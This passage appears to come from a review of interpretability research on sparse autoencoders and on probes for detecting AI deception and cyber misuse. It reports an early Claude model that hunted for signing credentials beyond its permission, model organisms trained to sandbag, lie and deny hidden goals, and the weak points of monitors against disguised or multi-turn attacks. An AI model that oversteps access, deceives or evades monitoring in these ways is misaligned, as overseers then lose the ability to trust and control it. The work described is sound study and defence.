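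In their 2025 position paper on SAEs, Peng and colleagues attribute these results to the information lost when an SAE imperfectly copies a model's activations. A probe with good labels can use the original activations instead. They add that Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to such findings by giving SAEs a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that this was the wrong test for SAEs, which are better suited to finding concepts that nobody thought to label. From speeches in the US Congress, for instance, an SAE produced features for criticism of inaction by Congress, for postal reform and for people named Katie or Kathryn. A researcher can check which of these features predict a speaker's party without having to guess the relevant concepts beforehand.

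Kantamneni and colleagues found two cases that partly support this argument. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the best SAE features responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice a flaw in the data, which was that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature's predictions repeatedly differed from the labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. But an ordinary probe also revealed both problems once they examined what it responded to. The SAE's practical advantage is that it provides many separate features to examine, often with descriptions.

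A feature used in this way is a lead, and researchers can check it without trusting the SAE. If a feature suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, they can ask people to rate how surprising new headlines are, then check whether the higher-rated ones get more clicks. Caesium's blue lines were also a lead at first, which Bunsen confirmed with chemistry.

### Do the same features come back?

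Researchers have often found that different SAEs learn different features, though they should learn the same ones if features are anything like elements. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ just because they started from different random points. Dictionary size can matter too, since a broad feature in a small dictionary may split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

The best evidence that some features are stable comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that a model's activations are sums of a few basic features and prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE should find the most common ones first and more of them as its dictionary grows. To illustrate why, they imagine someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the pair would save space, but describing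 a tree elsewhere would then take an extra word to cancel the pavement. Separate words are more efficient once the vocabulary is large enough.

The theory was tested on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for purposes such as search. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a close counterpart in each of the five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Between 26% and 59% of features recurred when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained on different collections of text. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the share that recurred was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

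Larger dictionaries also separated some meanings that smaller ones had combined in a single feature. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and the Transformers film characters. In the largest dictionary, several of these had their own features. Similarly, a better spectroscope resolved potassium's red line into two.

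Agreement on 70% of features is much better than critics of SAEs would have expected, but the other 30% did not persist. Features counted as counterparts if their cosine similarity reached 0.7, which is high for directions among thousands of activations but well short of identical. The theory also assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary, and three of the four SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test may not have done so. The comparison with principal component analysis also does not rule out that some recurring features reflect patterns in the text itself, which Heap and colleagues could find even in random networks.

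### The feature for risky code

A stable feature with an accurate name can still have an unexpected effect on a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an example from an early version of the model. A user asked it to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it had no signing credentials. When it said so, the user objected that it had managed before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

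An SAE feature that Anthropic had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points in this search and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading the memory. Going by the label, turning the feature up might produce more risky behaviour. If the feature works as a warning, turning it down should make the model more reckless.

Anthropic ran the model many times from the same situation, turning the feature down in some runs and up in others, and the search for credentials became less frequent either way. When Anthropic turned the feature down, the model did not try to read the memory and continued the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic turned it up, the model more often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other situations, a moderate increase in a feature of this kind made misbehaviour more common, and only a larger increase led to refusals.

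Anthropic explains this by saying that such features represent both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative association with it. A little of the feature may bring up the action as an option, while a lot of it triggers a refusal. To support this, Anthropic compared the feature with its directions for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all unpleasant and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but even those three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is fairly weak.

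The label correctly described when the feature was active, but nobody could have predicted from it what either change would do. The obvious guess about the effect had been right for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anyone who wants to make a model safer by adjusting a feature therefore has to test the adjustment in many situations and at several strengths.

Feature labels had to be interpreted carefully even when used for detection. Anthropic also used SAE features to search training records for signs of deception, cheating and similar behaviour, but had to discard groups of records in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it.

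### Clusters as spectral lines

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) took the comparison with spectroscopy literally and looked for structure in a model without using its activations or an SAE. In the kind of spectroscopy they adapted, a physicist shines light of different frequencies on a material and records which frequencies produce a strong response. They replaced the material with a language model and the light with a small change in the model's training data.

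The change consists of giving slightly more weight to one word in one context, such as the 2 in "a ** 2", a programmer's notation for a squared. Gordon and colleagues estimate how each attention head, a component that moves information between words, would respond. They call the response a susceptibility. To calculate it, they make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and compute

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

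Here φ is a quantity measured on one attention head, ℓ is the model's error in predicting that word in that context, and L is its average error on all text. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If three altered copies have φ values of 1, 2 and 3, and ℓ − L values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the covariance is −0.13 and the susceptibility is its negative, 0.13. A positive susceptibility means φ tends to be higher in copies that predict this word better.

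Each word in context gets one such number for every attention head. Gordon and colleagues calculated these numbers for 780,000 examples in Pythia-14M, a tiny model with 14 million parameters, and grouped examples with similar responses into 510 clusters. One cluster contained months and seasons, and another contained "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. The asterisk appeared in different clusters depending on whether it meant multiplication or marked text for emphasis, so the method was not just sorting words by spelling.

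Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched an SAE feature, meaning that some feature was unusually active on the words in that cluster and not on those in other clusters. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because no suitable SAE was available for the smaller one. It is encouraging that two such different methods agreed across two models, but a large dictionary makes some chance matches likely. Both models were also trained on the same text, so the agreement may reflect the text more than how either model works. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, partly because they put each example in only one cluster, while several SAE features can be active on it at once.

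They call each cluster a spectral line, but a cluster is a group of examples to which one model responds alike, and it reveals a pattern in language that the model has learned. The lines that Kirchhoff and Bunsen read in a flame came from light that the hot vapour gave off by itself, and they revealed substances in a sample. Each of those lines had a fixed place on a scale, whereas a cluster has no wavelength that another laboratory could look up.

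The clusters carry over to other models to some extent. Gordon and colleagues took the groups they had found in Pythia-14M and calculated responses in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The members of a group still tended to lie close together, while those of random groups did not. But searching the larger models from scratch produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the method may work less well on them.

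Gordon and colleagues also have a theory of why clusters form. They treat language as a mixture of patterns, which they call modes, and predict that examples will cluster if they share a strong mode that the model has learned to respond to. Calculating the modes would require the exact probability of every word in every context, which nobody knows. So they have to find a cluster first and then infer which mode produced it, whereas Bohr could calculate where hydrogen's red line should fall before comparing it with the measured one.

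## 2025 to 2026: probes for lying

Most of the truth probes of 2022 to 2024 classified statements that people had written. A lie detector has to classify what a model itself writes, such as a wrong answer when it could have given the right one. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained a linear probe to recognise when a model had been told to deceive, then tested whether the probe also recognised deception in more realistic situations.

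### A probe for the instruction to deceive

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training examples, which come in pairs. The researchers insert the same statement into both halves, as if the model had written it. In one half the model's instructions begin "Pretend you are an honest person", and in the other "deceptive" replaces "honest". The training uses only the start of the statement, such as "The blue whale is the", before the word that would make it true or false. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

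The words are the same in both halves, so the probe cannot succeed by judging the statement. But it can use anything the instruction changes, and an instruction to deceive may also shift a model from recalling facts towards inventing things. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

The probe still transferred well to some very different tests, with an AUROC above 0.96 when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation (sandbagging). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the UK AI Security Institute corrected that recall to 73.2% in its replication.

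Cooney and colleagues traced the difference to how the released code set the threshold. The probe scores every word of an answer and averages the scores. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold should be the average that only 1% of ordinary honest answers exceed. The code instead pooled the words of all those answers and used the score that 1% of the words exceeded. Long answers contribute most of the words in this pool, so a few short honest answers with high averages barely affect the threshold. This may be why it came out too low. The error did not affect the AUROC.

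*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much recall can depend on the threshold. One of its probes, which detects when an AI agent falsifies something, had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. The agent was Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed a record of what Gemini had done. The probe therefore detected how GLM-4.7-Flash represents the record of a deceptive run, and can't have detected an intention inside Gemini.

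### Liars that may not be lying

In most of these tests, a model lies because its prompt tells it to or puts it under pressure. Researchers also want to detect lying that a model has learned in training, so they use model organisms. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

Password-locked models do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. Such a model may have learned to produce wrong answers when there is no password, without representing that it is underperforming. One team wrote that its password-locked models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, a detector that scores these models as honest is right, but the evaluation counts it as wrong.

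Asking the models does not solve the problem. Many of these organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, and even the ordinary version, which has no hidden goal, gave false confessions in response to four of 22 questions about its objectives and training, including that it had a hidden objective.

Cooney and colleagues therefore made their own organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They described the hidden behaviour in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and recorded the model's reasoning and answers. Another model made small corrections to these, and the original model was then trained on the results without the prompt. This gave 13 organisms with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind fabricates citations when asked about AI safety, and another gives wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other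 languages. Two more kinds assume the user's gender, one that the user is a woman and the other that the user is a man. Both state this assumption in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues kept only the runs in which the reasoning showed clear signs of the belief. But they had also trained the reasoning, so the organisms might have been reciting it. They therefore gave some of the organisms new tasks to which the belief was relevant but which did not mention it. For example, the French translation of "I went to the bakery" depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms with an assigned gender for the user acted on it in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. Even a perfectly consistent organism would not reach 100%, because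 the tasks did not always require the belief.

This is much better evidence than earlier model organisms offered, but it is circular, because verifying a belief is already a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some existing method reveals in at least some setting. Kirchhoff and Bunsen avoided this problem by purifying their reference salts chemically, without relying on spectral lines. Nobody has a comparably independent way to establish what a model believes.

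The circularity also favours some detectors. Cooney and colleagues had a language model read each organism's reasoning and judge whether the answer was a lie. This judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the best of the four detectors they tested, but the organisms were in the test because their reasoning revealed the lie.

### From instructed lies to trained ones

The other three detectors do not judge the written reasoning. One is an Apollo-style probe. Another, which Cooney and colleagues developed, reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third uses no activations. After the suspected lie, the model receives 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the detector classifies the pattern of log probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

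For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also had ordinary models answer trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. These are the median results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
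| Logprob classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The balanced accuracies overstate the loss. An AUROC of 0.75 means the Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. The threshold came from ordinary text, where it flagged 1% of answers, and it was evidently too high for these lies. If it also flagged 1% of the organisms' honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe caught only 5% of the lies, since (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52.

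The table also doesn't show that training caused all of the loss. Cooney and colleagues used the system prompt about the user's gender to instruct an untrained Qwen model to tell the same kind of lie. The Apollo probe and the logprob classifier failed to detect this kind of lie whether it was trained or instructed, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51 on the instructed version. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the instructed version, so its lower score on the trained organisms probably does come from the training, which can change what a probe reads.

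Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to be better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models. Nobody knows yet whether that also holds for lies that models learn in training. Cooney and colleagues still consider lie detectors potentially useful as one auditing tool among several, because even a detector of general misbehaviour could help to find a problem. They would need a much better detector to be, say, 95% sure that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

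### Truth or the prescribed answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the choice of training examples can make a truth probe do worse than guessing on a model that deceives. Such a result therefore doesn't prove that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

The demonstration is a game in which a system prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

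| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example. A probe for the prescribed answer would be trained on the same activations and labels, so it would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Neither adding more conversations with allies nor testing the probe on allies it had not seen would help.

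With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Here are four invented conversations with rivals and the scores that such a probe might give them:

| Conversation | Probe's score | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

As a detector of the secret bit, the probe should score A and B above C and D. It does so in one of the four pairs (B above D), so its AUROC is 0.25. As a detector of the prescribed answer, it should score C and D above A and B, and it does so in the other three pairs, which gives 0.75. Every pair that counts against one interpretation counts for the other, so

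AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

(a tie counts as half for each). A probe that looks terrible at detecting truth is therefore equally good at detecting the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu then used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, to play the game. Each prompt set a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a probe could not succeed just by reading the letter or digit the model was about to write. The trained model lied to every rival in the evaluation. At its last layer, a truth probe trained on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs. A probe trained on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still contained the secret bit in a form a linear probe could read.

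A reversed copy of the first probe would get the allies wrong, so the second probe was not simply the first one reversed. Training on allies does not always produce a reversed probe. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The labels alone therefore don't determine whether a probe is reversed, which also depends on the model.

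Probes can both succeed and fail on a single model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Two probes were tested on one wording, one trained on that wording and the other on a different one. Both were 100% accurate on allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the probe trained on the tested wording had an AUROC of 0.080, and the other had an AUROC of 0.986.

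Sodium caused a similar confusion before 1860 because it contaminated nearly every flame. In conversations with allies, truth and the prescribed answer always occur together, as sodium did with whatever else was in the flame. Testing a probe on rivals separates the two, as purifying the samples did for sodium. Adding rivals to the training data has no counterpart in chemistry, however. It produced a new probe with a different direction, whereas purification revealed which element the yellow line had always belonged to.

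Jayabahu notes several limits to the result. The system prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. It also had about twice as many training examples as the other probe, including some labelled conversations with rivals, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would not have. Because the trained model almost always gave the prescribed answer, the experiment can't show whether the probe detects that answer or the answer the model was about to give.

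In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Gemma's mixed-training probe performed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which suggests that it was not just reading a copy of the prompt. But no model deceived rivals reliably in that version. The probe's success also does not show that the model uses the information. When Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma, at most two of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

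Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the failures in other studies. To find out, somebody would have to test the probes from those studies on examples where truth and the prescribed answer differ.

### Hidden goals and 163,016 transcripts

The research organisation FAR.AI tried to build a better lie detector by training it on far more varied data. *Telling FIBS* describes a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model's last reply contains something the model believes to be false.

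For its training data, FAR.AI used falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so it didn't have to verify beliefs. In a typical example, an assistant answers a question either truthfully or falsely, and the user asks whether the answer was accurate. The assistant is lying if it says "yes" after a false answer or "no" after a true one. A probe therefore can't identify the lies by detecting only the word "yes" or only a false first answer. Jayabahu used the same remedy for different confounds.

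The most flexible of FAR.AI's four kinds of probe is a small neural network. It combines activations from six layers and from every word of the last exchange, so it is not limited to one direction.

For the hardest test, FAR.AI took seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues had made, added an eighth, and asked each one whether it had a particular hidden goal. A denial was a lie if the goal was the organism's own and true if it belonged to another organism. FAR.AI then removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no" replies.

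As a baseline, it used the organism's own probabilities for answering "no" and "yes" to that question. This needs neither activations nor any training.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, own probabilities | Recall at 2% false positives, probe | Recall at 2% false positives, own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional GPU company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
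| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Gives wrong answers to maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, which is impressive for a probe that learned from a different kind of falsehood. But the organisms' own probabilities did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. Although the organisms had learned to deny their goals, they still tended to give "no" a relatively higher probability after a lie. The probabilities were clearly better for the two organisms with beliefs about the user's gender, and the probe was better for flattery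 and citations. Both methods had a median recall of only about 40%.

Like the June study, this one kept only lies that were visible in the organism's reasoning, so it provides little evidence about lies that don't appear there.

### The organisms that the probe missed

The probe did worst on the organism that gives wrong answers to maths questions. FAR.AI argues that this may be the right result, because the model may not believe that it has a hidden goal when someone only asks about it. In its reasoning, this organism tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas the gender organisms write that they know the user's gender. A second method, in which a language model answers questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 80%. When FAR.AI put a maths question and the organism's answer earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC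 rose from 63% to 93%.

That explanation is possible, but it uses a detector's failure as evidence that there was nothing to detect. Cooney and colleagues had found that on 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming, so they seem to have the belief at least while doing maths. The added example also changes the test by putting a wrong answer in the conversation. A denial then contradicts the text, and FAR.AI had trained the probe on that kind of falsehood.

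FAR.AI built the eighth organism to test what happens when a model has a goal in only some situations. A line in its system prompt identifies the user as a business customer or a free-tier user. The model steers business customers' questions about graphics processors (GPUs) towards the fictional company Bird Labs and denies doing so, but it behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the lies to business customers at a false-positive rate of 2%, and it flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users.

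On FAR.AI's interpretation, the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that has no hidden goal, so its denials are true. If so, the probe was right not to flag them. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would still have missed the hidden goal it pursues with others. Even a perfect lie detector would not help, because it can reveal a goal only when the model treats that goal as its own.

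### June and October compared

The June study's best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained lies and a median AUROC of 0.75. FAR.AI's probe had a median AUROC of 0.91.

An appendix to *Telling FIBS* compares the two studies more closely on the seven organisms they share. The June study took its honest answers from control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age, while FAR.AI used honest denials of other organisms' goals. The June figures for the separate groups are approximate because FAR.AI read them off a chart.

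| AUROC | Four organisms with various behaviours | Two gender organisms | Maths organism | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe, June | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| FAR.AI's neural-network probe | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| FAR.AI's linear probes, lowest of four layers | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| FAR.AI's linear probes, highest of four layers | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

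The linear probes in the last two rows had the same training data as the neural network but used only one layer and one word. They did no better than the June probe when using the worst of four layers, and closed somewhat more than half of the 0.19 gap between the medians when using the best. The design of the probe therefore accounts for at least 0.09 of that gap. FAR.AI has not separated the effects of the other differences, which include the training data, the questions and the place where each probe reads the activations. It also chose the best layer using the test results, which makes the linear probes look slightly better than they are.

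The median of 0.94 is higher than the 0.91 in FAR.AI's main test partly because the tests differ. In this comparison, the text the model processed still included the written reasoning, which openly states the hidden goal. The main test removed the reasoning and added the question about truthfulness.

FAR.AI's results show that probes can do better on these organisms than the June study found. They don't overturn the study's conclusion about high-confidence claims, because a typical recall of 40% would leave most lies undetected. FAR.AI also reports that its probes are competitive with text-reading monitors at catching AI agents that secretly pursue a side task.

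### One signature or several

FAR.AI's varied training data would matter less if every lie had the same signature. Natarajan and colleagues tested whether lies share a signature by training 2,000 probes with different pairs of instructions, sets of facts, layers and ways of choosing words. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts.

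The probe built from the original honest and deceptive instructions had AUROCs ranging from 0.374 to 0.984 across sets of lies. Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The original probe averaged 0.689 over ten sets of lies, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 0.797.

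Some of that last gain is luck, since the best of many probes will look good on the data used to choose it. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time. With 16 probes, chance would give about 6%, so part of the advantage of specialised probes is real.

However, there do not seem to be 16 separate signatures. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, so they were probably detecting much the same thing. Other types formed looser groups, and the probe for counterfeiting resembled none of the others.

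One example suggests what the original probe may have been detecting where it did badly. A model had to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to lie outright did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it was detecting whether the model gave the prescribed answer more than whether the answer was true.

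Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that different kinds of lies share part of a signature. They trained a probe on lies that Llama-3.1-8B told in role-play and tested it on three other kinds. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm whether it had traded on inside information, 0.706 for the model's written reports of such trades, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

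They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and searched for a few that worked well on each new kind of lie. They still trained the probe only on role-play, but restricted it to those directions. With around 15 of them, its AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the written reports and about 0.83 on sandbagging. The role-play activations had already contained the shared information, but ordinary training had given too much weight to other things.

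This search needed labelled examples of the new lies, which someone looking for an unknown kind of lie would not have. When a language model instead chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the AUROC was 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The searches for the three kinds of lie also picked mostly different directions, with only five shared between any of them, which is hard to reconcile with a single signature of deception.

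Another way to look for a shared signature is to compare a model's activations as it plays different characters. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had a small Llama model answer questions as eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three main directions in which the characters differed. Probes limited to those directions generally transferred better from one set of lies to another, though some did worse on lies like those in their own training data. The models had only 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger ones.

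von Klinski and colleagues tested directly for three confounds that earlier probes might have learned in place of truth. In one test, the prompt rewarded wrong answers until the false answer became the more probable one. In another, the model played a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but did not have to say so. The last made the model choose between a correct sum in the wrong kind of brackets and an incorrect sum in the right kind. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe, whose training data included true answers that broke instructions, passed all three, although the same researchers designed both the probe and the tests.

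Their work also shows that researchers disagree about what a lie detector should flag. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie, even when the model is playing a character who believes the statement. FAR.AI looks at what the model believes in the given situation, so it accepts the denials to free users as true. When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, a probe should flag the statement if it tracks the assistant's beliefs but not if it tracks the character's.

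## 2026: probes in deployed models

Companies have begun to run probes on the conversations people have with their models. Most of these probes look for misuse by the user, not for lies by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it added such probes to the public versions of Gemini.

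A company could instead have a second language model read every request, but this might double its computing costs if the second model were as capable as the monitored one. A probe uses activations that the monitored model computes anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes added almost no computation and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

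### A short signal in a long text

The simplest probe in the Gemini study gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores. Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and every harmless token scores −1. If the prompt also contains 100 harmless tokens, the average is

(100 × 10 − 100 × 1) / 200 = 4.5

The study's long test prompts had around 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. If the same request is hidden in one of those, the average is

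(100 × 10 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999

which is almost the same as for a prompt with nothing harmful in it. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, because it is 10 in both prompts.

But with the highest score, a single unlucky token is enough for a false alarm, and a long prompt has many tokens. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens would trigger a false alarm about once in 5,000 times. For 900,000 tokens, the probability would be

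1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 0.59

Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise for further tests. Their probe computes a weighted average of the scores in every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Averaging usually dilutes a single stray high score among nine ordinary ones, but a harmful request that fills the whole run still produces a high average.

| Error (%) | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest run of ten | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
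|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3 | 2.7 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Deliberately disguised attacks missed | 47.6 | 3.9 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 44.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4 | 17.5 | 6.7 | 14.1 |

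The "highest token" column shows one of several probes of that kind. That probe caught nearly every attack but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, too many to be usable at that threshold. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts but missed only 3% of the long attacks. Training another probe on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe did much worse on attacks whose purpose emerged over several turns and on deliberately disguised ones. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks and 1,928 short ones, which may explain part of the weakness on multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues do not expect better probe designs to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Flash, which reads the text, also missed a fifth of the disguised attacks.

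### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that a language model needs to check the same prompts. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper threshold. The language model, Flash, judges only the prompts in between, about 8% of the total in one setting.

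Kramár and colleagues report that this cascade made fewer errors than either method alone. They also describe one that outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Passing on 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as checking them all, so the cheaper cascade presumably passes on fewer or shorter prompts.

The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving, because the error bars are wide and most of the cascades' results overlap. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that their probes are better than language models, but in their main results the selected probe has a combined error of 2.64%, higher than Flash's 2.04%. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that begin with a probe.

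### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

The Gemini probes monitor what the user sends. In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues presented a probe built at Reflection AI for its model Beam, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. This probe also monitors the model's reasoning, replies and actions as the model produces them. It updates a small memory at every token, so its score can rise when the model starts to help with something harmful and fall again if the model refuses.

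They trained it on 52,387 conversations from real use, outside vendors and simulated attacks. A language model divided these into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It labelled more than a million chunks by answering a series of questions about the company's cyber policy, and left a chunk unlabelled if its answers were inconclusive.

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text of each chunk and what came before it. They chose two thresholds, one that flagged at most 1% of harmless conversations in a validation set and one that flagged at most 5%.

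| Result on new data (%) | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 65.0 | 27.7 | 93.1 | 72.7 |
| Harmful conversations detected | 80.2 | 64.9 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 0.98 | 1.22 | 5.44 | 5.85 |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

At the 5% setting, the two methods were about equally good at recognising that a conversation contained harmful content, but the probe was much better at locating it. Kimi K3 judged each coding session as a whole, so the last row is not a like-for-like comparison. On isolated requests, the language models Alfano and colleagues tested were better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

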